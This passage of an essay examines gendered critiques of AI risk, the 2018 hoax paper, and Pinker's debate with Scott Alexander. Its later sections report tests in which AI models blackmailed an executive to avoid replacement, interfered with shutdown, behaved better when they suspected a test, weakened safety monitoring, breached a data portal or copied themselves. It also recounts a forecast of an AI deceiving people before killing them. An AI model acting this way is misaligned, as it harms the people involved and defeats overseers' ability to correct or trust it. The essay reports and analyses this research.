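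Neither side has said much about what their disagreement over the causes of domination implies for AI. If domination comes from hormones, a machine without hormones lacks the cause, and Pinker's reassurance has some force. If it comes from institutions and culture, a machine could acquire it from the people who train it and the text they train it on. DAME's *The Well Actually* (2023) comes close to this view when it describes imagined robots that learned from men who fancied themselves "kings and captains of industry". Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan provided evidence for part of this mechanism in 2017, when they showed that standard machine-learning methods pick up human stereotypes from ordinary text. Their finding shows that a system can learn social attitudes nobody meant to teach it, although learning a stereotype is different from planning to take power.

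So the institutional account is a poor basis for Pinker's conclusion that the danger is small. DAME itself concludes that people should stop ruminating on imagined threats and build a different kind of AI. Crawford and Kielos-Marçal also want more attention on present harms. *The Gender Code* (2025), a paper on AI governance, goes further and proposes developing alternatives to risk-based governance, including rights-based approaches. Rights-based approaches could work well for a woman whom a hiring system has unfairly rejected, because she can bring a claim, but they offer less protection against extinction because no one would be left to bring a claim.

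Whether attention to extinction has taken protection away from people like her is a factual question. Kielos-Marçal wrote that concern about capabilities AI did not yet have was leading to fewer enforceable rules for existing systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give examples of such concern reaching politics. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A Californian bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. These examples show that politicians were considering these risks, but not that doing so displaced anything else. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for hiring software as well as for the most capable general-purpose models.

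### The hoax paper

In 2018 Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose submitted a paper combining many of these ideas to the journal *Feminist Theory*, under the name of a nonexistent scholar, Stephanie Moore. *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* argues that white men fear superintelligence because they expect it to subordinate them as they have subordinated women and minorities. It quotes Pinker's sentence about alpha-male psychology in support, presenting it as an admission by a "staunchly modernomasculinist" thinker, but a little later lists him among the philosophers and researchers worried about AI risk.

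It was one of 20 hoax papers that the three wrote to show that journals in gender studies and related fields would accept nonsense if it had the right politics. On 17 July 2018 the journal told "Moore" that two experts had thought the paper strong, and invited her to revise and resubmit it. The only comments attached were requests to shorten it and follow the journal's style. The paper was not among the seven that journals accepted, and by the hoaxers' account in Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), it was still at that stage when they ended the project.

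The letter does not reflect well on the journal, where somebody should have noticed that Pinker was on the wrong list. But we can infer very little about the scholarship of Adams or Cave from one favourable review in which they had no part. The review also doesn't show that *Feminist Theory* was worse than other journals, because the project had no control group, as critics quoted in Times Higher Education pointed out. The hoaxers would have had to send equally bad papers to journals in other fields to make that comparison.

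Lagerspetz (2020), in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, found that journals with higher impact factors were more likely to reject the hoax papers, and that the hoaxers improved by following reviewers' advice until their hoaxes were hard to tell from serious papers. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), then doctoral students in London, accused the hoaxers of misrepresenting their own work. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, checked several of the papers against the hoaxers' descriptions and agreed. The hoaxers said their best-known paper recommended training men like dogs, but Cole found that in the paper they had called the training "purely metaphorical".

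Cole did not examine the AI paper, but the hoaxers' description of it has a similar problem. In Areo they summarized its thesis as a proposal to program AI with "irrationalist" knowledge and give it control over humanity. In the paper's conclusion, however, they rejected a superintelligent instrument of control and asked researchers to consider how their fears about AI might be fears about themselves. Kielos-Marçal argued something close to this in earnest six years later, and it would be a genetic fallacy to reject the idea because the first people to submit it to a journal were joking. The hoaxers had also used a sentence of Pinker's as evidence, and Cole names him among the project's supporters.

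### Whose fear is it?

Russell and MIRI's reply to Pinker also answers the charge of projection, because a machine could take control as a means to almost any goal. But that reply defends the best version of the argument, which not everyone uses. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that human-like pictures of AI prevailed. One author expected AI to develop motives when it became aware of its "own mortality". Several others tied the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, which the coffee calculation does not depend on. Critics are right to ask where such a picture came from when a writer relies on it.

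Some of the people who make the better argument are women. Anca Dragan co-wrote the off-switch paper. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that training a model on human approval rewards it for appearing to do what people want. A capable enough model might then get the highest score by deceiving its trainers and eventually taking control of the scoring. No step in her argument refers to rank or rivalry. Outside research, Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest where she spoke.

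A few prominent women don't refute a claim about the majority, and men have dominated AI from the start. *Gender and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave the field its name. The proposal was for a "10 man study" and listed 48 people interested in the problem, all of them men. In a field like that, most of the people who warn about AI or dismiss the warnings will be men.

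If a field has 800 men and 200 women, and 10% of the men and 15% of the women fear an AI catastrophe, then 80 men and 30 women are worried. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings will come from men, even though women in the field are 50% more likely to be worried. Counting who issues warnings, as Crawford did informally, therefore can't show that the fear is a male one. It is more useful to compare the share of men who are worried with the share of women.

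Surveys of the public suggest that women are, if anything, more worried about AI than men. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, American women were less likely than men to expect AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. The same was true among the AI experts Pew questioned. This fits US research since the 1990s, which has found that women on average rate risks such as nuclear power higher than men do, and that white men tend to rate them lowest.

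These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of AI is limited to men who are used to being in charge. They do not settle the matter, because a woman who expects AI to be bad for the country may be thinking of her job or faked pictures of her daughter rather than extinction. Crawford could also reply that she was writing about a small group of rich men with unusual influence, whom a national survey would hardly reach. To test her claim, a pollster would have to ask about extinction separately and compare men and women with similar wealth and knowledge of AI.

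## Tests of AI behaviour, Hinton's call for maternal instincts, and Pinker's 2026 essay

In 2018 Pinker observed that no AI program had made a move to take over the lab. Few programs then could have planned this, so it was weak evidence about more capable ones. By 2025 companies were selling language models as agents, which carry out long tasks using email, files and other software. Researchers could now give an agent evidence that someone was about to replace it or switch it off, and watch what it did.

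### Blackmail and shutdown tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known of these tests in June 2025 under the title "Agentic Misalignment". Its researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main version, they gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industry. The model then read messages showing that the firm had changed direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair against him. The researchers counted how often each model threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement.

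| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

OpenAI's o3 resorted to blackmail much less often, in 9% of runs of an adapted version of the test. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the clash of goals, blackmail almost disappeared. So the models were reacting to their situation, not simply using any compromising fact they came across.

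These rates don't measure how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the scenario to leave the model few gentler ways to keep its position, and Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%).

Newer models misbehave less in such tests, and Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in this way. But Sonnet 4.5 also often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Its low rate of misbehaviour may reflect better values, a better ability to recognise tests, or both.

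Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. A model worked through easy maths problems, and partway through it read a notice that the computer would shut down before it could finish. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100. In a later paper, Palisade reported that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered as well, and that the highest rate of interference under any condition was 97%.

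Incidents have also occurred outside tests. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, took the breach as proof that the real danger from AI is mundane, and accused the companies of making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". An agent that breaks into a government system is a security problem whether or not it wants anything, but the company also needs to know why the agent did it, because how to prevent another breach depends on the reason.

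### Means to an end

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks models resist shutdown for the reason the risk argument gives. In a lecture in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned it was going to be replaced and copied itself to another server, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) asked him about this, he answered that any agent intelligent enough to create subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

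Anthropic's test partly supports this explanation. In one version, the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A model pursuing only that goal should accept being replaced if it estimates its own chance of success at 90% and its replacement's at 95%. Some models did use blackmail less often in this version, as the means-end explanation predicts, but many still used it, so something other than the assigned goal must have influenced them.

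The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts this whole account. She told Quanta Magazine that if you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't start gathering the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. She is right about people, but people also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison. Russell's robot had no such concerns because its designers left them out. Mitchell's objection is stronger against the assumption that a language model resembles Russell's robot. A language model has learned something about manners and law from human writing, and nobody has given it a single fixed score to maximize in everything it does.

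The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further. He thinks a machine could care about its survival only if, like a living cell, it had to keep itself from falling apart through its own activity. Self-preservation would then have to be its core goal rather than a subgoal. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works, so it asks whether the job could wait until tomorrow. He may be right about caring, but the coffee calculation doesn't require the machine to care about anything, just as a chess program can protect its king without caring whether it loses.

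### Instructions and role-play

A model may also resist because people have more or less told it to. Quanta Magazine compared Hinton's story with transcripts of a similar test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. The researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "Nothing else matters". They then gave it a company email saying the firm was about to shut it down because the two no longer shared that goal. The magazine's writer compared chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever scene their partner sets up.

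Even without such dramatic wording, instructions can be unclear. In Palisade's test, the model was told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with a sentence making clear that the shutdown took priority, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later found that clearer wording reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it, and that models resisted more when the prompt suggested that their own survival was at stake.

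Unclear orders therefore explain much of the shutdown result. They explain the blackmail poorly, because nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal information as leverage, the rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still very high for something it had just been told not to do. Role-play explains the blackmail better, but if the models had simply been playing along, we would expect more blackmail when they recognized the story as fiction, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less.

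Mitchell herself does not find the role-play explanation very comforting, because a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is only role-playing.

### Learning from human writing

A language model first learns by predicting text, much of which is about people, and some of it about machines, that lie, bargain and threaten when cornered. In the story Anthropic's researchers wrote, a desperate employee holds a secret about the boss, which in thrillers tends to lead to blackmail.

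Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra text about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful options more often, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the share of such choices from 45% to 9%. The experiment shows that stories about AI can affect how an AI system behaves, but it can't establish how much of the blackmail came from such stories, because the models were small by current standards and were answering questions about what they would do.

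This changes the dispute about the alpha male, because neither Pinker nor his critics at MIRI had considered a machine that learned the urge to dominate, or a good imitation of it, from the writings of humans, who had evolved it. Attributing a human dominance motive to such a machine would not be a mistake. Pinker would still be right that the motive does not come from intelligence, but knowing this would do little to help the people dealing with the machine.

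It also gives the feminist critics a new reason to object to the stories, because the projection they describe may become partly true if those stories end up in the training data. But human writing is also full of nurses, peacemakers and people who give up power when their term ends, and a model learns from them too. Which of these characters the model resembles depends largely on later training, in which a company rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others.

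How people treat AI systems may also matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who have estimated the chances of surviving advanced AI, concede that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they add that it would be stronger for systems living in hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. They divide the resulting risk into how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. With illustrative values of 60%, 30% and 20%, this route would add 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6 percentage points, to the risk. That is consistent with their claim that the argument takes a few percentage points off the probability that alignment succeeds.

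The catastrophe would resemble the servants' revolt in many robot stories, but it would not require a male temperament. Anyone has a reason to want more power if other people routinely frustrate their goals.

### Hinton's AI mothers

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton criticized technology companies for planning to keep AI submissive. He said this would fail because machines much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore proposed that developers try to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them.

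One of Bostrom's five instrumental goals was to keep one's final goals unchanged. This is usually a reason for alarm, because a machine with bad goals would resist correction, but Hinton's proposal uses the same tendency to protect people. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop loving it, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. A machine that truly cared about people would likewise choose to keep caring, even if it could rewrite itself.

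Hinton wants something like the AI "along female lines" that Pinker imagined in 2015, but he doesn't expect it to happen unless people work out how to build it, and he admitted he did not know how. LeCun replied that Hinton was describing a simplified version of a proposal LeCun had long made himself. Under that proposal, machines could act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed limits such as empathy and submission to humans. The two ideas differ more than LeCun allowed, because Hinton thought submission would fail.

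Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, called Hinton's framing wrong and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her point about agency reveals a weakness in Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it can't decide where the family lives or what it eats, and a good mother overrules a toddler many times a day. If AI is the mother, we are all like the toddler in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' self-driving car, who shouldn't be able to switch the car off. AI might keep us safe and well but still make every important decision itself. That would be a permanent loss of control, and so an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

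Feminist scholars had questioned the idea of a maternal instinct long before Hinton used it. The French philosopher Élisabeth Badinter argued in 1980 that mothers' devotion varies too much across history to be an instinct. Her best-known evidence was a police official's estimate that only about 1,000 of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780 were nursed by their own mothers, and that most of the others went to wet nurses, often far from home. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy thinks mothering has a biological basis, but she showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a mother's commitment depends on her circumstances, including how much help she has, and that mothers in desperate conditions have abandoned or killed newborns. On either account, motherhood is a less reliable safeguard than Hinton supposes.

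Sara Ruddick's *Maternal Thinking* (1989) is more useful to Hinton. Ruddick treated mothering as a kind of work, which men can do too, with three demands: keeping a child alive, helping it grow, and raising it to be acceptable to others. People learn this work through practice, and a machine might conceivably learn some of it. The second demand also answers Li's worry better than a protective instinct would, because helping a child grow requires a mother to give up control gradually.

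The objection that Hinton's proposal is essentialist applies mainly to the word "maternal". Every step of his argument would still work if he had said "parental". But "maternal", like the feminine manner of digital assistants, invites people to expect service, and a machine that looks after everyone all day with no needs of its own matches a familiar fantasy about mothers.

### Pinker and Alexander

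The argument between Pinker and the AI risk writers resumed in September 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander complained that Pinker's main contributions had been making or promoting the claim that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", along with remarks about paranoia and unconventional lifestyles.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, partly because such events "engage the psychology of dominance". He apologized for any inadvertent offence, said the accusation puzzled him, and distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. But he stood by his view that most catastrophe scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paper-clip machine.

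Alexander's summary of the gender charge was not quite accurate, because it turned the charge into a claim about why people are afraid. Pinker was criticising a premise, and a woman who relied on it would be making the same mistake. But his 2015 remark about "techno-prophets" had made Alexander's reading easy.

In October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) addressed four arguments from Pinker's letter. The first, which Pinker had also used against Aaronson in 2022, was that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, so nobody can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine.

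Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He also reviewed Pinker's earlier doubts about AI. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as not being able to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by October 2026, Alexander wrote, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

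To show that general intelligence is real, Alexander pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. The AI comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers gave the newer models more computing power and more text of every kind, which could have improved each skill separately. But Alexander's argument requires only that the models improve across these tasks, and Pinker's predictions about that improvement have done badly.

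None of this concerns what a machine would want, so Pinker could lose the argument about intelligence and still be right that intelligence does not bring a desire to rule.

Alexander had written that he would like to read Pinker's sentences aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each one. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in Quillette on 23 November, Pinker (2026) used the phrase against Alexander as his first heading. He began with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander had co-written in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system waits until people believe that alignment has succeeded, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that "AI 2027" had treated 2027 as the most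 likely year, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later.

The alpha-male charge would not work against this story. The machine shows no interest in rank and takes no revenge. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment", much as people have treated the animals that Aaronson mentioned in 2022. A critic can reasonably call this far-fetched, but would have to explain which step is unlikely. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) is an interview with Pinker from four days after the essay. Its episode notes include the old question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, worded without any mention of males.

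In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) replied to Pinker and Alexander in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. She thought they agreed on more than they admitted, since both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. She gave Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism, then took half of it back because he needed fifty pages. She also gave him a point for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points".

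That phrase is a fair criticism of anyone who treats such numbers as measurements, but it does not make the risk small. "Preposterous" is also an estimate, though not a numerical one.

In Robbins's account, Pinker's practical reassurance is still that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply themselves. In "AI 2027" the AI attacks only after it has its own factories, so the two men could agree that AI's dependence on people protects humanity while it lasts. They disagree about whether companies and governments would give up that control, and competition is a reason to think that some might.

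They also disagree about whether people should worry that machines suffer. Pinker called such worry "depraved". Alexander cited a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model associated with pain, and compared sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Robbins sided with Pinker, arguing that the pattern is only a record of words. But if Cappelen and colleagues' argument is right, people have a selfish reason to care how they treat a machine that acts on its goals, even if no machine can suffer.

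According to its subtitle, Pinker's essay explains "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". His safeguards include making companies liable for harm. Alexander also wants limits on computing power. Liability is useful even if the worst case never happens, because it gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. Limits on computing power would slow medical research along with everything else, so they are justified only if the chance of a catastrophe is large enough. Pinker and Alexander disagree most about how large that chance is.
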